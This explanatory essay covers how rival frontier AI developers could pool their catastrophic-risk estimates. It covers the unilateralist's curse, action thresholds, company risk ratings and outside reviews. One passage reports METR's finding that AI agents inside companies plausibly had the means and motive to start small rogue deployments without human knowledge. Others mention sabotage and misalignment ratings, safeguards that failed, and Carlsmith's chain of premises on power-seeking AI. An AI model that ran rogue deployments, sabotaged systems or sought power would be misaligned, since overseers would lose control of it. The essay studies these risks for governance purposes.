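# Combining rival AI developers' risk estimates before an irreversible step

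## Why separate decisions favour the most optimistic developer

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their time. Any one of them can take an irreversible step, one whose effects nobody can undo. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because the company cannot recover them once strangers have made copies. If such a step causes a catastrophe, it harms everyone, including rivals that held back because they thought the step too dangerous.

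Before the step, each company can form a risk estimate, which is the probability that the step leads to a stated catastrophe within a stated time. Their estimates will differ. The companies could act on a common judgment if they used a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities for the same event into one. Without such a rule, each company relies on its own estimate, and the most optimistic company in effect decides for all of them, even if every company is honest and means well.

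The subject became practical in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with other AI leaders, called for slower development as AI approached the point of improving itself without human oversight. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likened the companies’ position to a prisoner’s dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI’s *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Companies that agree on a standard may still disagree about how risky a given step is, and they then need a way to decide whose estimate counts.

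### Odds, log odds and two kinds of error

A probability *p* can also be written as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log odds, is a convenient scale for small risks. Going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies a risk by ten, while going from 50% to 50.9% barely changes it, yet both are increases of 0.9 percentage points. In log odds, the first increase is 2.31 and the second is 0.04.

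A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of several hundred events, about one in a hundred will occur. Nobody can run that check on a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer's estimate of 1% can be judged only by the reasoning behind it or by the developer's record on other questions.

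Estimates go wrong through random error and through bias. If five people weigh the same parcel on five cheap scales, random error will scatter their readings above and below the true weight, and the average will probably be closer to it than most of the single readings. If all five use one scale that reads two kilograms light, their readings will agree, but the average will also be two kilograms light. This is shared bias, an error in the same direction in all the estimates, and averaging doesn't remove it.

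### The action threshold

How low must the risk be before a step is worth taking? Let *B* be the gain if all goes well and *L* the loss in a catastrophe, both measured against not taking the step. The expected value of proceeding is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *L*), which gives the rule

proceed only if *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the step is still worth taking. Equivalently, the step is worth taking only if the odds of catastrophe are below *B*/*L*. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 66, the probability threshold is 1/67, or about 1.5%.

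The inputs to the formula are hard to choose. A company that counts only the harm to itself will use a smaller *L* than one that counts the harm to everybody, and at *L* = 9 the threshold is already 10%. The formula can also show how large a loss would make the step not worth taking at a given risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of countries racing towards superintelligence, defines a “catastrophic threshold” as the point where the potential cost of an unaligned superintelligence outweighs the expected payoff of the race. The study uses a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, under the simple rule above, the step stops being worth taking once *L* exceeds about 5.7 times *B*.

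The rule also assigns no value to waiting, which is often wrong because a developer that waits can learn more and decide later. If waiting has a value *W*, the threshold falls to (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + *L*), so a *W* of half the gain cuts it from 1.5% to 0.75%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts from economists' general version of this point, that under uncertainty the value of delaying an irreversible investment rises with the loss a mistake would cause. Given these stakes, a 1.5% threshold that assigns no value to waiting is therefore on the permissive side.

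Five hypothetical developers, A to E, face the same irreversible step and accept the same threshold of 1.5%. Each gives a single figure, which is tidier than real developers' assessments.

| Developer | Risk estimate | Odds | Log odds | Expected value of the step | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | +0.93 | proceeds |
| B | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 | +0.67 | proceeds |
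| C | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | +0.33 | proceeds |
| D | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | −0.34 | refrains |
| E | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | −5.70 | refrains |

Developers A, B and C would each proceed alone. The step happens if any one developer proceeds, so it would happen even if B and C changed their minds. Developer E thinks the expected loss is more than five times as large as the whole prize, but E's restraint does not change anyone's exposure to the risk. Whether this is a bad result depends on the true risk. If it is 0.3%, everyone can expect to benefit from the optimists' decision. At 3%, the step has an expected value of −1.01, and three of the five developers would still have taken it.

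### The unilateralist’s curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named and formally modelled this problem. The unilateralist’s curse is that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. In one of their illustrations, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favour, and the temperature drops. They also cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have done it in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits “could do little harm”. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

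In the model, *N* agents consider the same initiative. None of them knows its true value, *V*\*, which may be positive or negative. Each agent's estimate is *V*\* plus an error. The errors are independent draws from one distribution, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*. Every agent wants what is good for all and acts if its own estimate is above zero.

Take an initiative that is in fact harmful, so that *V*\* is negative. An agent wrongly acts only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability *m* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). All *N* agents avoid the mistake with probability (1 − *m*)^*N*. So the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

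*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

The following values come from this formula, assuming, as Bostrom and colleagues do, that errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

| True value of the initiative | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 52.2% | 84.2% | 99.9% |

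When an initiative's true value is −1 and four agents decide separately, the probability that at least one mistakenly goes ahead is 49.9%. Among harmful initiatives, the mildly harmful ones are the most likely to go ahead, because a modest error is enough to make them look good. Very harmful initiatives are less likely to go ahead, but this protection weakens as the number of agents grows. Separate decisions work well for beneficial initiatives, because somebody nearly always goes ahead.

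A simpler version of the argument uses no distribution. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a bad step safe. Each is right 80% of the time, but all five are right only 33% of the time (0.8^5). If they decide separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will judge the bad step safe.

When agents decide separately, the one with the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. This happens even though every agent in the model acts for the common good and the individual errors are symmetric around zero. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth. With five independent normal errors, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and with twenty it is 1.87.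 Adding agents therefore tends to push the highest estimate further above the truth, even as it brings the average estimate closer.

The article's examples are irreversible initiatives, but the curse also exists in a milder form when an initiative can be reversed. Others can then undo the damage, though this takes resources and may lead to a tug-of-war with whoever started it. The same mathematics applies in reverse when every developer can veto a step. The most pessimistic developer then decides, and good steps fail too often.

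### Three ways to lift it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general remedy called the "principle of conformity". Under this principle, an agent who acts for the common good and knows that others could take the same step should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to achieve this.

In collective deliberation, the agents share data and reasoning before anyone acts, which helps correct the errors behind their differing estimates. But this is slow and expensive, and sharing the information can itself be dangerous, for example if a developer had to explain a hazardous capability to its competitors. Even people who have read the same files and talked at length can disagree about whether a project is worth the risk.

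The meta-rational way needs no communication. An agent asks what its own estimate is worth *given that* its decision turns out to matter. If others are going ahead anyway, its choice changes nothing. It matters only if everybody else has refrained, which suggests that everybody else saw something discouraging. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, write this as an application of Bayes’ rule, with “win” standing for being the deciding agent:

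P(*V*\* | win) = P(win | *V*\*) P(*V*\*) / P(win).

They then calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before the agent acts, assuming that true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1, which is one standard deviation of the error, with four.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a 1998 analysis of jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer and concludes that the curse afflicts only agents who ignore what the others' silence implies. Suppose five agents each receive a private impression, good or bad, that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand. An agent with a good impression is 75% confident that the step is good. If the other four follow their impressions and have all stayed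 silent, that probability falls to 1/(1 + 3^3), or 3.6%, so the agent should stay silent too. But if every agent reasons like this and stays silent whatever its impression, silence carries no information, and the agent should trust its own impression. The solution is for agents with a good impression to act only some of the time.

In the post's formulas, five such agents who want to act whenever a step is more likely good than bad will each act on a good impression about 43% of the time. At least one of them then takes a bad step 43% of the time, compared with 76% when they all simply follow their impressions, but nobody takes a good step 14% of the time. A majority vote among the same five approves a bad step only 10% of the time and rejects a good one just as rarely. Reasoning alone therefore removes less than half of the excess, and it requires each agent to have a fair idea of how many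 others could act and how reliable they are. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people would manage it.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if identical agents with the same preferences cannot communicate, the best strategy they could all adopt is also a Nash equilibrium. No single agent can improve the outcome by departing from it, so these agents need no enforcement to keep to the right degree of caution. Rival companies are not identical and have different preferences, so the proof gives only limited reassurance about them.

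The remaining way, moral deference, lets agents keep their beliefs but changes who acts on them ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even an arbitrary norm, such as letting the tallest agent decide for everyone, removes the selection for optimism. Bostrom and colleagues prefer to rely on existing laws and customs where those would suffice, or on a majority vote among the agents able to act. An agent who cannot organise a vote can imagine one, and act only if it expects a majority in favour. As a precedent for a new procedure, Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until the Asilomar conference settled on guidelines in February 1975.

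In the paper's five-agent model, majority voting gives a payoff close to that of agents who know the true value. In the simple case where each agent has a 20% chance of error, a majority of five wrongly approves a bad step 5.8% of the time, compared with 67% when each agent decides separately.

However, a vote is crude because it discards the size of each developer's risk estimate. Developers A to E would approve the step by three votes to two, and Developer E's 10% would count the same as 1.6%, since either is one vote against. When the loss is 66 times the gain, the group would want to know the difference between 1.6% and 10%, and pooling the probabilities themselves is one way to preserve it.

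The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents cannot act only because they judged the initiative bad long ago and so never developed the means. Excluding them biases the vote towards approval. Frontier AI looks like a strong example. People who think the technology is too dangerous to build have some reason not to found or join a company that builds it, so a panel made up only of developers may lean optimistic.

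### Where institutions already help, and where they do not

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument, writing that it "has the advantage of being true", and asked how often it matters in practice. He answered that societies have already built institutions that keep the curse in check, often without intending to. A single city could probably afford to start a geoengineering project, but it seems very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world, because it would have to get through international negotiations, which also make the parties share information. Similarly, a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects should send the drug forward, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs and stopping at the first doubt would waste good ones. Markets even benefit somewhat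 from entrepreneurs who are too optimistic about their own ideas.

Armstrong named three settings where these protections are weak: tail risks (small probabilities of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies. Societies prepare badly for very rare disasters. Data on such disasters are also scarce, so estimates rely heavily on models and different actors reach very different figures, which makes the curse worse. He placed future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, in all three settings.

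In the drug example, the researcher can be optimistic because someone at a later stage can still say no. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can stop the release, so any checking the group wants has to happen beforehand. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the worry more broadly, arguing that conformity, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already suppress too much independent action.

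Developers may also knowingly take a bad step, which is a different problem from the curse. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. When a player compares going first with coming second, the harm from a catastrophe is the same either way, so only the prize affects the choice. Players therefore deploy even when the expected result is negative, and a larger catastrophe does not deter them.

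This conclusion assumes that a rival is already racing. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who let the players choose beforehand whether to cooperate and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's proposed remedies, private liability and sharing of the prize, change the developers' payoffs, whereas pooling changes their beliefs. In a race, developer D might estimate the risk at 2%, accept the threshold of 1.5%, and proceed anyway for fear that A will get there first. A better estimate would not stop D, but an agreement binding all five developers to one pooled figure might.

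### What pooling is meant to repair

The errors in the five estimates are easiest to see in log odds, where each developer's estimate is the sum of the true log odds, a bias shared by all five, and the developer's own random error. Suppose the true risk is 3%, or −3.48 in log odds. The five estimates average −4.58 and range from 2.33 below that average (developer A) to 2.38 above it (developer E). When the developers decide separately, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate. Pooling helps by averaging the estimates, which roughly cancels the random errors.

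The average is still 1.10 too low, so the five developers together put the odds of catastrophe at about a third of their true size. Chance may explain some or all of this gap, because the random errors of single developers in this example have a standard deviation of roughly 1.74, which averaging five of them reduces to 0.78. The gap could equally come from something all five have in common, such as a safety test that overlooks the same failure in every model or a commercial interest in a low figure. The five estimates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. More independent estimates will shrink the gap if it is due to chance, but if the cause is shared bias, averaging the estimates of a hundred developers who rely on the same test will give a more precise figure that is still too low.

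## What developers publish about risk, and how to make it comparable

Developers A to E each gave one number for the same event. At the end of 2026, real developers mostly describe risk in words such as "low", and they apply those words to different harms and different sets of models. Some of their employees give percentages, but these are personal forecasts about a much larger question.

### Company ratings

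Anthropic comes closest to publishing a risk estimate. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) gives overall ratings for four threats, but no percentages. It rates the risk of sabotage, in which an AI system tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely, as "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to the risk that AI helps individuals or small groups produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low", and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

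It did put a figure on severity. A very large impact from sabotage could mean, for example, raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood starts at 2%, successful sabotage would raise it to 3%. A developer who gives sabotage a 1% chance then thinks it adds 1% of that one-point rise, or 0.01 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. A second developer with exactly the same view, asked directly how much sabotage adds to that chance, could answer 0.01 percentage points, and the two published figures would differ by a factor of a hundred.

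In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which replaced the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". (Misalignment means, roughly, that an AI system acts on aims its developers would reject.) Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the claims supported a rating of "very low" and that the company settled on "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

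Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose a company is 95% sure that it understands its models. It puts the risk at 0.1% if it is right and 4% if it is badly mistaken, so its overall estimate is about 0.3%. If its confidence falls to 80%, the overall estimate rises to about 0.9%, even though the company still thinks it probably understands its models. The word "low" is consistent with Anthropic having reasoned like this, but Anthropic may instead have meant that the probability was about the same and that it was less confident in it.

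The two ratings also cover different things. The February report looked mainly at Claude Opus 4.6, and the August report at two stronger models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks excluding them was an error, because recent failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental harm. The move from "very low" to "low" therefore doesn't measure a change in one quantity, since the later rating covers a narrower threat from stronger models.

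The other leading developers instead mostly publish judgements about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets similar "critical capability levels". Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 assessed models by whether they would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat scenario.

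Some of these documents contain numbers. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical conditions for deployment, including that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries in a test. OpenAI's figures describe the size of a harm and xAI's threshold is a failure rate on a test, so neither is a probability of catastrophe. None of the four frameworks requires the company to publish one.

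A model's capability level can strongly affect a decision. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Turning such a finding into a risk estimate also requires judging how likely people are to misuse the capability and how often the safeguards would stop them.

### What outside reviewers made of the ratings

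METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating of "very low". Part of the case rested on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

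The sample size alone is a serious limitation. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answer no to a question, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all employees who would answer yes is 17%. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of that research.

Yet METR agreed with the rating. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept the criticism that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

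The August ratings had a similar reception. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

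METR had much fuller access for its November work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the two organizations used the same word for the risk but differed over whether the threshold had been crossed. The published ratings are consistent with Anthropic's "low" meaning 0.1% and METR's meaning 1%.

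Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those same developers would have to pool their estimates with Anthropic's. An advantage of pooling numbers is that a company can give its rivals a percentage without giving them its research secrets. But the rivals then have to take the percentage largely on trust, unless somebody they all accept has seen the evidence behind it.

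### Four companies in one assessment

METR has tried something closer to a joint assessment. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies'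 approval. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It published no pooled probability of a rogue deployment or a catastrophe.

The terms of the pilot show how hard it would be to collect estimates from rivals. Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. A company has the strongest reason to leave when the findings look bad for it, so silent exits would tend to make the group look safer than it is.

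One developer's withdrawal could change the decision. The plain average of the estimates from Developers A to E is 2.72%, which is above the 1.5% threshold. If Developer E, who put the risk at 10%, withdrew and nobody mentioned it, the average of the remaining four would be 0.9%. The step would then look acceptable, although nobody had learned anything new about its risk.

METR openly acknowledged the other compromises it made. It let companies redact or anonymise their information, and noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. Pooling requires somebody to compare the companies' estimates, but not necessarily in public.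 The assessor could record each company's figure in a private report to that company, like those METR wrote, and publish the figures without names.

### Why staff forecasts look so much higher

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the forecast, which followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns.

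Hubinger's figure does not contradict his employer's "low". In autumn 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of that summer as "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account of the pilot from inside Anthropic, the internal review team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The rating covered particular models that one company had already built, while Hubinger's forecast covers every developer and ten years of models that mostly do not exist yet.

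Someone who expects the risk from AI to grow could call the present risk very low in the first few reports and still forecast a risk above 10% for the decade. Suppose that all the models in use during the next six months together carry a 0.1% risk of killing everyone. If every later half-year carries the same risk, the total over ten years is about 2%. If the risk grows by a fifth every half-year as models become more capable, the total is about 17%. Averaging the 0.1% and the 17% would produce a number that estimates neither the six-month risk nor the ten-year risk.

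Some critics think nobody should publish numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence that are both missing here. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic, by contrast, could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but says the public takes an alignment lead's "10%" as an expert measurement.

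Gold is right that these figures are judgements, and developers who publish them should say so. But the objection applies equally to "very low", which is also a claim about an event nobody has observed. A developer who takes an irreversible step acts as if the risk were below its action threshold (1.5% for Developers A to E), whether or not it writes the number down. Judging that the risk is under 1.5% probably takes as much expertise as judging that it is 10%.

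Numerical estimates also convey more information than verbal ones. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. The forecasts became less accurate, and those of the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The questions were resolved within months or a few years, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.5% risk of catastrophe from a 1% risk. It does suggest that rounding a careful estimate to a word is a poor way to express modesty; it is better to give a range and the reasons for it.

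### How differently people read the same word

If developers keep describing risk in words, somebody has to convert the words to numbers before pooling the estimates. Research on probability words suggests that this conversion would be unreliable. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gave an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65:35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

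Readers have particular trouble with small risks. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) described side effects to 120 patients, using words for some and numbers for others. Patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect put its probability at 18% on average, while those who read the numerical version put it at 2.1%. Even 2.1% was far too high, since "rare" officially meant less than one in a thousand. Harris and Corner (2011) found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* that people also attach higher numbers to the same phrase when the outcome is worse. A company that calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low" may therefore mean one in ten thousand, while an anxious reader may take it to mean one in twenty.

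An official scale helps only partly, because organisations have adopted different ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses a different scale from American intelligence agencies.

| Phrase | Who uses it | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | IPCC | 0 to 10% |
| Very unlikely | US intelligence agencies | 5 to 20% |
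| Exceptionally unlikely | IPCC | 0 to 1% |
| Rare | EU medicine leaflets | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| Very rare | EU medicine leaflets | below 0.01% |

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probabilities the authors intended. Many answers fell outside the official ranges and closer to 50%, even when readers could look at the table that converts the panel's terms to probabilities. Readers did better when the sentence gave the range beside the term. Developers could easily copy this practice, but they would need finer categories. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both 0.1% and 10%, so it would apply to every estimate from Developer A's to Developer E's.

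Each developer should supply its own number, with a word beside it if it likes, because an organiser who converts words into numbers can bias every estimate in the same direction. Suppose all five developers write "very low" and mean 1%, but the organiser reads the phrase as 0.2%. This divides the odds in every estimate by about five, an error of 1.62 in log odds. The error is larger than the gap of 1.10 in the earlier example, and pooling would leave it in place because all five estimates share it.

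### Writing one question for every developer

Numbers are comparable only if they answer the same question, so the developers have to agree on the question before anyone estimates. For the publication of a model's weights, they could each give two probabilities:

1. If a developer publishes the weights of this model on a stated date, how likely is it that AI causes an event that kills at least one million people within the following five years?
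2. How likely is such an event in the same five years if no developer publishes the weights of a comparable model?

Developers first need to agree on which event they are estimating and how severe it must be, rather than each deciding for itself. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A developer could reasonably think the second kind of event is ten times as likely as the first. A death toll is a crude measure, and the question above would miss a bloodless seizure of power, so the developers might ask about that separately.

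The time span can change an answer just as much. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years. Published weights stay available indefinitely, and people may find more dangerous uses for them later, so a span of a few months would leave out much of the danger. But estimates for distant decades are mostly guesses about other technology. Five years is a compromise, and the developers could also ask for estimates over one year and ten years.

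Anthropic's ratings depend partly on filters, monitoring and controls on who can use its models. Once a company has published a model's weights, outsiders can run the model without these safeguards. A rating of "low" for a model behind a company's own safeguards is therefore not an estimate of the risk from releasing the same model's weights.

Safeguards also fail in practice. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Mowshowitz points to a cybersecurity test in which AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. A developer whose risk estimate assumes working safeguards should state that assumption and give a second estimate for the case where they fail.

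The last choice is between total and added risk. Total risk is the answer to the first question, and added risk is the first answer minus the second. If a developer answers 5% and 4%, the step adds one percentage point. The action threshold is based on added risk because it compares taking the step with not taking it. Unless developers are told which figure to report, one might report 5% and another 1%, and they would appear to disagree even though they hold the same view.

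Anthropic's Risk Reports draw a related distinction between "marginal" risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can mislead when every company uses it. Suppose one publication of weights creates a 5% risk, and later ones add nothing because outsiders already have what they need. If each of five developers expects a rival to publish anyway, each can honestly report an added risk of about zero. Any sensible average of those reports is also about zero, even though the developers together create a 5% risk. This is why the second question above includes the assumption that *no* developer publishes.

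Each answer should also come with a range and a short account of the evidence behind it, so that an assessor can see when two companies rely on the same test. The developers could split the question into parts, as Anthropic does when it splits its misalignment risk into the chance of a problem, the harm it would do and the share that safeguards would fail to prevent. They would still need to agree on the final event whose probability they are estimating.

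### Pooled estimates and the calls for common limits

The developers had a natural occasion to propose something of this kind when they called for restraint in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped the leading companies could establish common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He also proposed agreements between governments, which he ranked by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before addressing safety.

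None of these measures includes pooled risk estimates, and neither does OpenAI's November proposal for shared safety standards. Some of the measures don't need them. Governments can ban the use of AI for biological weapons, for example, without agreeing on how likely an attack is. But a common standard for releasing a model needs pooled estimates, because somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the companies will judge it differently.

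Amodei has proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and he immediately committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman said that OpenAI would follow. These evaluators could check whether a company's estimate refers to the agreed event and safeguards, and whether it has any basis in the evidence, without passing the company's secrets to its rivals.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. For pooling, the power to revoke access may be the most serious of these problems, because a company could use it just before the evaluators report an estimate it dislikes. Developers could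 reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance that the evaluators will announce any withdrawal and publish the pooled figure with and without the departing company's last estimate.

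## Pooling the parts of an estimate or only its total

A developer that gives a risk estimate such as 1% has usually considered several smaller questions, such as how likely the model is to have a dangerous flaw and how likely anyone is to stop the harm in time. An organiser can pool the developers' total estimates, or pool their answers to the smaller questions and multiply the results. The two methods often produce different figures from the same answers, which can change the decision.

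### Chains of conditional probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three events, *A*, *B* and *C*, all happen. Its probability is then

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If a model has a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw, a flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an attempt at serious harm, and such an attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding, the total is 0.5%. The conditions matter. The 25% is the failure rate of safeguards against a flaw that has already escaped testing, which may be much higher than their failure rate in general.

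*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, contains the best-known chain of this kind in AI safety. It gives a probability for each of six premises about the years up to 2070, conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
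| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When other researchers reviewed the argument and gave their own probabilities, their totals ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to over 75%.

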